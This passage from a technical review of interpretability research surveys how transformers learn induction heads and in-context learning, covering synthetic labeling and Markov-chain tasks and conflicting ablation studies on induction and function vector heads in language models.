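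But their own measurements don't fit this addition very well. When they trained ordinary transformers on the task with one attention pattern, the delay grew with sequence length to the power 0.80, not 1. Two such patterns would give 1.6, well below 2.25. They also found that the optimiser, the architecture and details of the task all change the exponents. The measured 2.25 supports a steep increase with the number of pairs, but its closeness to 2 is weak evidence for the theory's particular mechanism.

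A network that guesses among the partners present in a sequence already reaches the 5% threshold when there are 20 pairs or fewer, so for short sequences the measurement may mark when the network starts guessing rather than copying.

### Adding memorisation to the model

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (July 2026) adds memorisation, which the models described so far leave out. It also extends the symmetry argument to cross-entropy loss, to networks with more layers and heads, and to a wider family of tasks, including some that need several lookups in a row.

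For two layers with one head each, training involves 28 numbers: 4 for the first layer, 16 for the second and 8 for the output. The four that matter most are the three strengths of the induction circuit and a fourth number that makes the network output a token's memorised partner. When the researchers allowed only these four to change, training followed much the same course as in the unrestricted network.

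The memorising strength grows first, since it needs no help from the others. It then removes most of the signal that copying would learn from. Suppose that a fraction f_r of queries are rare tokens that the network cannot memorise, and that a common token has an unusual partner with probability f_v. Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

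f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If 10% of queries are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 5% of the time, the factor is 0.145, which leaves about a seventh of the original gradient for learning to copy. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's theory.

Burstiness has the opposite effect, because if the relevant pair appears b times among many others, the gradient for the induction circuit is about b times as large. This gives a mathematical reason for the benefit of burstiness that Chan and colleagues observed in 2022. Zucchet and colleagues found the same dependence in their single-pattern model, where repeating the relevant token B times shortens the plateau by a factor of about B.

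The proof assumes that all common tokens are interchangeable, apart from their memorised partners, so it can distinguish common tokens from rare ones but can't represent the gradual decline in frequency of a Zipfian distribution. It also shows only that weights keep the required structure once they have it. The paper gives experimental evidence, but no proof, that randomly initialised weights move towards this structure during training.

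The number of important directions may not stay small on harder tasks either. On a task with two lookups, the trained networks used several additional directions that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

### Why attention keeps sharpening after the jump

A theorem in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* concerns the end of training in a simplified version of the benchmark, where the query exactly duplicates an earlier vector and the network must output the vector after it. The previous-token layer is perfect and frozen, and the output is already correct. Only the matrix W, which compares the query with earlier vectors, is trained.

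For a query e whose match is e_t, the margin over another vector e_j is the difference between their matching scores:

margin = (e_t − e_j)ᵀ W e

A larger margin gives the match more attention relative to e_j. Many matrices W give every match a positive margin. Scaling up any of them sharpens attention and brings the squared error closer to zero, so a low error by itself does not determine which one the network learns.

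Under the theorem's conditions, gradient descent brings the direction of W closer to that of the max-margin solution, the smallest matrix for which every margin is at least 1. W also keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so attention becomes more concentrated on the match.

The rate in the theorem implies that the closest competitors' share of attention falls only as the inverse square root of training time, so a hundred times as many steps reduces it about tenfold. This slow decline fits the handicap that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain why copying fades.

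The conditions are fairly demanding. The loss must approach zero, and the sum of the squared gradients over training must be finite. The training vectors must also have a suitable geometry, which the paper proves is very likely when they are long enough relative to the number of competitors. Some terms specific to squared error must also stabilize or become negligible, which the researchers checked on one representative run. In other runs, the cosine similarity between W and the max-margin solution generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 in the time available, so it is unclear whether W was converging slowly to that solution or approaching something else.

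The theorem assumes that the previous-token head and the output are already in place, so it removes the dependence between parts that explains the plateau in the other models. The paper leaves the sharp drop in deeper transformers as an open question.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether an easier strategy has to come first. The three-vector model has no easier strategy, so it has to escape from a point where all slopes and curvatures vanish. In Reddy's formula, guessing provides a slope if there are more labels (L) than pairs (N). In the model of Muşat and colleagues, outputting the average always lowers the loss, because the network reproduces a vector instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Their model therefore cannot reproduce the failures that Reddy saw when L = N.

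The three-vector model puts the plateau too early, at the point where nothing has been learned. The networks of Singh and colleagues were already guessing between the two labels in the context when they reached their plateau, so their output had begun to develop.

The choice of loss affects how visible early progress is. With eight pairs and 32 labels, guessing can remove 40% of the cross-entropy loss before the circuit forms, while averaging removes only about 6% of the squared-error loss. So the same kind of partial solution can look like a slow descent in one experiment and an almost flat line in another.

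Starting from zero weights makes the proofs possible, but it also removes the differences between heads. If two heads start with the same weights and the rest of the network treats them alike, they receive the same updates and remain identical, so a model of this kind can't explain why one induction head forms before the others. In three-layer networks with random starting weights, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* found that small changes in two starting strengths could determine which of three possible induction circuits the network learned. A larger starting value did not always help a circuit, and a circuit sometimes benefited when a large starting value in a second circuit held back the third.

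When inputs are orthogonal, every match is exact and every non-match scores zero, so the number of classes does not affect how hard matching is. However, Singh and colleagues found that more classes delay it. Orthogonal inputs also exclude variation within a class, which removes one of the reasons copying fades.

Reddy's formula also mispredicts the effect of the number of labels. For two pairs, its starting slope is −0.12 with 5 labels and −0.17 with 15, so the output strength should grow faster at first when there are more labels. In the clamping experiments, however, more labels made copying much slower to learn. This is probably because s₃ stands for all the labels at once, whereas a real network has to learn a separate output for each label, and each label appears less often when there are more of them.

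## Synthetic tasks in which copying cannot give the answer

An induction circuit can only repeat a label that is already in the sequence. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) changed Reddy's task in *Beyond Induction Heads* to find out what a network learns when copying isn't enough. In their version, the same classes have several labelings, each of which gives every class a random label and stays fixed throughout training. All the pairs in a sequence follow one labeling, and the network has to work out which.

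Here is a small example with four classes and three labelings:

| Labeling | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the sequence A 1 B 0 C ?, the pairs follow labeling 2, so the answer is 3. Neither that label nor another C occurs in the sequence, so there is nothing to match or copy. The network must have memorised C's label under each labeling, and it uses the examples to work out which labeling applies.

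The main runs use T = 3 labelings, K = 64 classes, L = 32 labels and N = 4 pairs, and the query's class may not be among the exemplars. In runs with a single labeling and the query's class always included, the usual induction circuit formed in one jump.

### Three phases

The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. Its accuracy rose in steps, with plateaus at 30–40% and about 75% before it reached 100%. In each layer, Minegishi and colleagues measured how much the query attends to itself and to all the labels together, and how much each label attends to the exemplar before it. These measures changed abruptly when accuracy did.

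| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | The query alone |
| 2 | About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | The query and the labels present |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its exemplar | Query attends to the labels | The query and whole pairs |

In the small example, a network in the first phase can only narrow the label of C to 2, 3 or 0, so it is right a third of the time. In the main runs, accuracy in this phase is slightly higher because two labelings sometimes give a class the same label.

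In the second phase, the network uses which labels appear in the sequence, but not which item each label is paired with. If the labels are 0 and 1, labeling 3 is ruled out because it assigns 0 to C, so the answer could be 2 or 3. If they are 2 and 3, only labeling 3 is possible and the answer must be 0. Accuracy averaged over the three labelings is two thirds. Distinguishing A 0 B 1 from A 1 B 0 requires the pairing, which the network doesn't use until the third phase.

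Reddy's networks also learned to use the labels in the sequence before they learned to use the pairs. They treated those labels as possible answers, whereas here a label's presence can rule it out.

The first layer of the final circuit works like the previous-token head of an induction circuit, but the second layer differs because the new task may contain no match for an induction head to find. The query instead gathers information from the labels in general, and the classifier combines it with the query's class to produce a memorised label.

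Minegishi and colleagues infer from the shared first layer that learning to copy contributes to this more demanding ability. They did not test this by training a network on copying first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, training on copying first helped little with function learning.

A network can reach the last phase without going through the earlier ones. The researchers trained networks that could use only the attention patterns of a single phase. Those restricted to the first or second phase levelled off at that phase's accuracy, while the one restricted to the final phase rose to 100% without levelling off first.

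However, an accuracy of 100% doesn't prove that the network uses the pairing. With 32 labels, a wrong labeling would give four exemplars the same four labels in a different order less than once in 40,000 sequences. A network that used only which exemplars and labels were present, and not how they were paired, could therefore also be almost perfectly accurate. The evidence that the network uses whole pairs is the attention from each label to its exemplar.

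### What the labels alone can settle

To calculate how much the labels reveal, Minegishi and colleagues simplified the task. There are two labelings, and every class has a different label in each. Within a labeling, each label belongs to exactly one class (K = L). No class occurs twice in a sequence. They also masked all attention except the patterns of the second phase.

The query then has two possible labels. The correct one cannot appear next to an exemplar, because only the query's class has it. The wrong one does appear if the class that has it under the current labeling is among the four exemplars. These come from the K − 1 other classes, so the probability is 4/(K − 1). When the wrong label appears, the network can rule it out, and otherwise it has to guess:

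accuracy = 4/(K − 1) + ½ · (1 − 4/(K − 1)) = ½ + 2/(K − 1)

This gives 79% for K = 8, 63% for K = 16 and 56% for K = 32, and the trained networks matched these values almost exactly.

The formula does not explain the 75% accuracy in the main runs. Two classes share each label on average in those runs, so a label next to an exemplar can still be the answer. But if each class draws its label independently, about one label in eight goes unused under any given labeling, and seeing an unused label rules that labeling out. Seeing four labels rules out a particular wrong labeling about 43% of the time. Elimination alone would bring accuracy to about 54%, and the network can gain more because some labels are more common under one labeling than another.

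In both versions, the labels provide less information when there are more classes. The main network skipped the second phase with K = 128 or 256, and the first phase with K = 32. Stronger variation within classes also removed the early phases, presumably because both depend on memorised labels, and variation makes labels harder to memorise. With 16 or more pairs in a sequence, accuracy rose to 100% in one step.

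Adding labelings lowered the first plateau roughly in proportion to 1/T and delayed the next jump, but the jumps remained even with 18 labelings. When one labeling was much more common than the others, the network memorised it first, and accuracy on the rarer labelings then skipped the query-only phase.

### Several heads hide the phases

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, without the plateaus. In both layers, one head kept attending from the query to itself, as in the first phase, while the other developed the final circuit after passing through the labels-only pattern around step 30,000. The attention measures still shifted abruptly, but these shifts were not visible in the accuracy curve. With four heads per layer, two heads ended up in each role.

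Accuracy also rose more smoothly in networks with four or five layers, whose first two layers still contained the final circuit. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that a network learned gradually. This matters for language models because their loss usually falls smoothly.

### Choosing a labeling is not inferring a rule

In the task that Minegishi and colleagues call "in-context meta-learning", the network only chooses among a few labelings that it has memorised. Because the labels are arbitrary, the examples A 1 B 0 do not determine the label of C under a labeling the network was not trained on. The task therefore cannot test whether a network infers a new rule.

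The country-and-capital prompt is similar, since its examples only select a relation that the model has already learned. But a language model has learned a great many relations, whereas the examples given to this network select from at most 18 labelings.

### Random labels in language models

Minegishi and colleagues also shuffled the labels within each sequence while still counting the original answer as correct. Accuracy on these sequences rose when the second phase began, as expected if the network uses the labels without regard to their exemplars. They suggest that similar circuits in language models explain the surprising finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) that randomly replacing the labels in a prompt's examples barely hurts performance.

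Min and colleagues tested language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, and they replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's label set. Scores generally fell by no more than five points, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Two other changes caused larger drops. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly.

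Unrelated texts hurt performance, which doesn't fit a circuit that reads only the labels and the query. Another difference is that "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment analysis by their meaning, whereas the labelings in the synthetic task all use the same meaningless symbols. Shuffling also keeps the same labels, which identify the labeling, while Min and colleagues drew labels at random, which changes how often each one occurs. The synthetic network shows one way to tolerate wrong labels, but the only language-model evidence in *Beyond Induction Heads* is a check of attention patterns in GPT2-XL that did not involve random labels.

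Later work also found that wrong labels often matter more than the averages suggest. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that accuracy across 17 datasets fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels that were wrong. This rate ranged from slightly below zero to about 0.8 on individual datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Wrong labels reduced accuracy least on tasks where the model barely beat chance to begin with.

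Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary prompts mix. When the examples have random labels, a model can only recognise a familiar task and apply what it already knows. When the examples are correct but symbols (numbers or letters) replace the label words, the model has to learn the mapping from the examples. Across 16 datasets, as models grew, accuracy stayed about the same with random labels but rose steeply with symbols. With 32 examples, the largest models did better with symbols than with random labels.

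Reversed labels are a stricter test than random ones because they give the model a consistent alternative to follow. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed every label in the examples and scored the answers against the original labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state-space models and hybrids can also pick up reversed labels on some tasks, so the ability does not require a pure attention architecture.

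Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models gave to the correct labels. Random labels almost always lowered them when the model could do the task at all, and LLaMA-2 70B did worse on all nine tasks. They offer four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

- Accuracy is less sensitive than probability.
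- The harm grows with the number of examples, which stayed at 16 in the main experiments.
- Only one of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
- Some scores may have been close to chance even with correct labels.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the researchers supplied private messages they had sent each other, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. LLaMA-2 models did better than chance and improved with more examples. They had no stored answer to select, unlike the network that chooses among three labelings.

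Tolerance of random labels is therefore strongest in smaller models with few examples, and a circuit that reads only labels could explain at most part of it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes the closest counterpart in language models. It scores each head in Llama 3 and other models separately on how strongly it promotes the labels as a group and on how well it favours the correct label over the others.

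Removing the top 3% of heads on the first score cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% on the second score lowered accuracy by about 30 points but the share of valid labels by only about 10 points. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the heads that promote the labels as a group. This makes sense in prompts where each label follows a colon, because a head that matches colons attends to every label, regardless of what the texts contain.

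These results support a distinction between reading the labels and learning the mapping, but trained language models do both at once. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. The single-head network went through a more orderly sequence of phases.

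### Counting over many matches

Copying a single label is also not enough when earlier matches disagree. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a table of transition probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such chains, with a new random table for every sequence.

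Suppose there are three symbols and the current one is *a*. It has occurred seven times before, followed five times by *b*, twice by *a* and never by *c*. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each count. It gives *b* a probability of (5 + 1)/(7 + 3), or 60%, *a* 30% and *c* 10%.

An induction circuit needs only a small change to come close to the best estimate. The first layer stores the previous symbol at each position, as before. The second layer divides its attention equally among all the positions that follow an earlier *a*. Averaging the symbols at those positions gives 71% *b* and 29% *a*, and the difference from the best estimate disappears as sequences get longer. Edelman and colleagues call the second-layer head a statistical induction head.

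The networks began by giving every symbol the same probability. They then learned to base their predictions on how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and after a plateau they switched quickly to counting pairs. One-layer networks never made this switch. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages, while single-head networks did no better than pair counting.

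The simpler solution, predicting from the frequencies of single symbols, seems to delay learning to count pairs. Edelman and colleagues trained some networks on chains where these frequencies carry no information. These networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In Reddy's task, by contrast, the easier strategy of guessing helped the network learn to copy. Learning symbol frequencies apparently gives the network little it can use to count pairs.

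### Recognising a stored process

Those experiments used a new table for every sequence, so there were no fixed tables to memorise. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) instead drew all training sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains with ten symbols. A network can then either count pairs of symbols or identify the chain and use its memorised table. The second strategy predicts well from a shorter sequence, but it fails on new chains.

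Their two-layer transformer, which includes feedforward layers, used different circuits for the two strategies. For counting it formed a statistical induction head. For recognising a chain it formed what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, which involves both attention and feedforward layers:

1. The first attention and feedforward layers turn each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector.
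2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, without looking for a match. The average is a "task vector", which indicates the chain.
3. The second feedforward layer combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the stored probabilities.

To test this account, they took the task vector from a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

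The encoding of pairs must be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for each symbol, the average would record how often each symbol occurred but not which symbols were paired. The same reasoning applies to the final circuit in *Beyond Induction Heads*, which has a broadly similar structure. That network has no feedforward layer between its two attention layers, so an even average over the labels would lose the pairing. Either the query weights some labels more than others, which a measure of total attention to labels cannot show, or the classifier works without the pairing.

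The circuit the network used depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the network learned to recognise chains and never formed an induction head. With more, it formed the induction head first. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, recognition eventually replaced the induction head's counting, much as copying fades in few-shot classification. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect the induction head to last. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from the time recognition took to replace counting, which grew steeply as the number of chains approached that threshold.

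The first threshold depends on how quickly the two circuits are learned relative to each other, as in Nguyen and Reddy's earlier theory. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous symbol roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feedforward layer the identity of the current chain, which made memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. The second threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve.

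A task recognition head can generalise to new chains without relying on memorised tables. Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified network that can only average pair vectors and decode the result. When it was trained on enough different chains and its task vector had roughly as many entries as a transition table (100), it predicted new chains about as well as pair counting does. Generalising this way requires much more capacity and more varied data than an induction head needs.

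### Applying a relation to a new item

None of these tasks requires the network to apply a relation to an item for which it has never seen the answer. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that does. It uses two groups of entities with the same pattern of relations among their members. Each entity has a counterpart in the other group, and a special symbol, *f*, marks these pairs. The network trains on facts of the form "entity, relation, entity", on chains of two relations, and on most of the counterpart pairs. In the test, it receives an entity and *f* from a pair left out of training, and must give the counterpart.

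The prompt contains no examples, so the network must rely on what it has stored. The default set-up uses 20 entities and a network with one layer and one head. The network first memorised the training facts, then combined pairs of relations correctly, and only later found the missing counterparts.

By then the two groups had taken on similar shapes in the space of entity vectors, so that roughly the same shift led from each entity to its counterpart. At the position of *f*, attention retrieves the vector of the source entity, and the residual stream adds the vector of *f* to it:

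counterpart ≈ source entity + *f*

The result resembles the vector arithmetic that earlier work found for abstractive tasks in language models. Because the shift is the same for every entity, it also works for pairs missing from training, which a memorised list of counterparts could not cover.

This ability was more fragile than the ability to combine relations. It did not appear with only 100 relations, perhaps because that is too few to distinguish the entities. With 1,000, the network acquired it and later lost it. Moderate weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made it appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevented it. Vectors of length 128 or 256 worked better than those of length 64 or 512.

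Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The prompt described two small groups with matching relations and gave examples of counterparts, so the models had to work out the correspondence from the context. In the later layers, the vectors of counterparts moved closer together as the probability of the correct answer rose. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational, and they have not yet shown that disrupting the alignment would stop the models from finding the answer.

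## Switching off heads in trained language models

Few-shot tasks in natural language can differ from the synthetic copying task in two ways. The answer may be missing from the prompt, as when the model has to name the capital of Egypt after seeing examples for other countries. Or the answer may be in the prompt, but the model has to understand the text to find the right example. For example, in a prompt that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the most useful earlier review may share no words with the new one.

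| | Matching the form is enough | The model needs the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in the prompt** | Repeating a list of nonsense tokens | Labelling film reviews |
| **Answer missing from the prompt** | Capitalising a word | Naming a country's capital |

The synthetic task belongs in the top-left cell. Film reviews fit their cell less well, because a short prompt may lack the right label and a model that knows the word "positive" may hardly need examples. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that Llama-3-8B labelled 92.4% of reviews correctly with no examples and 94.6% with ten.

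Researchers study which mechanisms a trained model uses on such tasks by ablating some of its attention heads and measuring what it can still do. They have reached opposite conclusions about induction heads.

### Scoring the heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. A function vector head is an attention head whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt show. Adding up the average outputs of these heads on antonym prompts, for example, gives a function vector for antonyms. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without antonym examples can make the model answer with antonyms.

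The induction score is the same repeated-sequence check that *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* uses, here with 50 random tokens. The function vector score, which Todd and colleagues devised, takes three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many ordinary prompts for one task, each with ten examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in a new prompt, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer show the relation.
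3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Because the average covers many prompts, it carries information about the task in general and very little about any particular example.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others, 5–15% of the selected heads were. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score.

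### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over their task prompts. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, with randomly chosen heads as a control. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to measure the effect of ablation.

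Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. As more heads were removed, however, the function vector and induction groups increasingly contained the same heads.

They therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When they ablated either induction heads or function vector heads, they left the top 2% of the other kind alone. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads was still very damaging. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

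In the smallest models, however, switching off either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than switching off random heads did. In models with more than 345 million parameters, switching off induction heads affected it more than switching off function vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think this is the main reason their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues, who had relied on this measure.

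Results in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* suggest why the two measures diverge. After the first few tokens of a text, removing function vector heads hurt predictions by a roughly constant amount, while the harm from removing induction heads grew with position. A head that helps equally at early and late positions does not change the token-loss difference, because its effect cancels out.

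### Function vector heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight saved versions of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No induction head had a high function vector score earlier in training.

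They offer two explanations. In the first, a head learns to match and copy as a step towards the more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the order of events, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores. In the second, the heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because they now do several jobs. This would explain why the scores are correlated, but it also implies that function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, and removing them still did a lot of damage.

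Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation, but call it a conjecture. The one-way pattern is weaker support than it may seem, because function vector scores stayed low until long after the induction heads had formed. A head therefore had little opportunity to change from a function vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before function vector scores rose. Induction may have contributed to this early rise, or other changes in the model at the same time may have caused it.

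### Evidence that induction heads matter

Crosbie and Shutova had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

Some of their tasks used arbitrary labels. In one, a sequence of four letters gets the label "Foo" if it repeats a pair, like P L P L, and "Bar" if it is random. Others used natural text with either meaningful labels or Foo and Bar. The model's answer was the permitted label it gave the higher probability. The table shows Llama-3-8B's percentage of correct answers with ten examples.

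| Task and labels | Intact model | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Foo/Bar | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 |
| Film reviews, Positive/Negative | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| Film reviews, Foo/Bar | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
| Is a sentence subjective? Yes/No | 74.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Is a sentence subjective? Foo/Bar | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 |

Removing 3% of the heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. InternLM2-20B was less affected, falling from 88.1% to 72.5%.

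Switching off induction heads also lowered accuracy when the query shared no words with the examples. In one such task, a fruit followed by an animal was labelled Foo, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was labelled Bar. If the query was "mango shark", "mango monkey" could not be one of the examples. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 69.4% when the top 3% of induction heads were switched off, but only to 98.3% when random heads were switched off.

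Crosbie and Shutova also measure the damage as a share of the accuracy the model gains from examples. Removing 1% of the heads reduced this gain by 113% on film reviews with natural labels, but the ten examples had added only 2.2 points there. On the subjectivity task with natural labels, examples had added 22 points, and the ablation removed 64% of that gain.

They then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that an induction head should use, from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. Doing this to 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, almost as low as when they removed the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention in 3% of heads reduced accuracy more than removing the heads did (to 61.2%, against 72.5%).

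What these heads attend to clearly matters. But blocking attention from the final colon to the tokens after earlier colons hides every label in the prompt, both right and wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads select the example most similar to the query.

### Overlap, task choice or method

Both pairs of researchers measured few-shot accuracy in these experiments, so the token-loss difference cannot explain the disagreement. The kind of ablation cannot explain it either. Crosbie and Shutova got similar results when they set the heads' outputs to zero, with accuracy on repeated letters falling to 59.5% instead of 59.7%. Yin and Steinhardt's results also kept the same pattern when they used zeros or the output of another, randomly chosen head.

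Model size does not explain the difference between the two studies' results. If induction heads matter less in larger models, they should have mattered least in Crosbie and Shutova's models, which were larger than any in the other study.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from the few that are also function vector heads. This could be part of the answer, but their own figures limit how much it explains. In the seven models without overlap, ablating the top 2% of induction heads removes none of the top function vector heads, so excluding those heads from the ablation changes the result only when more heads are ablated. Yet Crosbie and Shutova saw large effects after ablating just 1%. They did not calculate function vector scores, so their two models may have had more overlap than usual.

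The choice of tasks explains more. Yin and Steinhardt list 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, and removing copying heads should do little harm on most of these. Crosbie and Shutova used tasks with two to four labels, and those labels nearly always appear in the prompt.

The film reviews give the clearest comparison, because only the labels change while the model, texts and ablated heads stay the same. Removing the induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 2 points with natural labels and by 23 with Foo and Bar. Foo and Bar have no meaning as labels, so the model has to get the mapping from the examples. InternLM2-20B did not show the same effect on film reviews, where its score fell by less than a point with Foo and Bar. But when it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell by about 4 points with natural labels and 18 with arbitrary ones.

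The two scores also favour function vector heads in the comparison. A head gets a high function vector score by improving answers on few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Function vector heads are therefore chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, so their importance for few-shot answers is less surprising. Scoring and testing on separate tasks shows that the effect generalises, but doesn't remove this advantage.

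The evidence fits the view that induction heads matter when the model has to take an arbitrary label from the examples, while function vector heads matter when the examples mainly indicate a task the model can already do.

### When no example has the right label

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, varied whether the correct label was in the prompt, using six classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Llama 3.2-1B averaged 73.4% when at least one example had the query's label and 14.5% when none did. Llama-3-8B averaged 80.5% and 21.7%.

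Most of the accuracy on these tasks thus depends on having the label in the prompt, though not necessarily on copying the most similar example. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary was the expected word. If every example is labeled "positive", the prompt doesn't show whether the other label is "negative" or "bad", so some of the lost accuracy comes from the model choosing a different word for the right class.

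The remaining accuracy depends partly on denoising heads, which attend mostly to the query itself. A model that sees only "Donald Trump, label:" may answer "President" when the task is to give the person's gender. Denoising heads, few of which were induction heads, help remove information about the query that is irrelevant to the task. Switching them off in Llama 3.2-1B lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 56.5% when the label was present and from 14.5% to 1.1% when it was absent.

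This account does not extend to countries' capitals. The researchers trained a filter that keeps only part of the information in the query's representation. The filter helped the model name people's professions, which many people share, but not capitals. Each country has its own capital, so the model can't simplify the query by discarding what distinguishes one country from another.

### Copying concepts instead of tokens

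Some heads copy meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word that the model's vocabulary splits into several tokens, as in "w-ax-wing". They took a head's output from just before the word was due to repeat and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. If this raised the probability of the second token, "ax", the head was probably carrying the whole word. Heads that copy single tokens instead raise the probability of the next token, "w".

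There was little overlap between the heads that copy tokens and the heads that copy concepts. Token-copying heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to store its meaning.

To test what each kind of head does, Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words, followed by a partial second list to complete. Without its token-copying heads, Llama 2 7B failed to repeat nonsense tokens but could still translate the list. Removing the concept-copying heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense tokens. It could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since it can use either kind of head to do so. Three other models behaved similarly, though the separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B when its token-copying heads were removed.

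Models that had been repeating a text began to paraphrase it when 32 token-copying heads were removed. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single equivalent line.

Concept-copying heads also differ from function vector heads. In one experiment, researchers took the outputs of concept-copying heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them while Llama 2 7B was translating a word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads changed the language instead, so that outputs from a French–English prompt made the model answer a German–Russian prompt in English, with the meaning unchanged. The two groups overlap, however, and in both Llama models the strongest concept-copying head was also the strongest function vector head.

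In translation, the prompt already contains the meaning of the answer, and the examples show which language to put it in. Some abstractive tasks are therefore closer to copying than they look. Naming a country's capital is still different, because copying the concept of Egypt does not produce Cairo.

### What goes into a function vector

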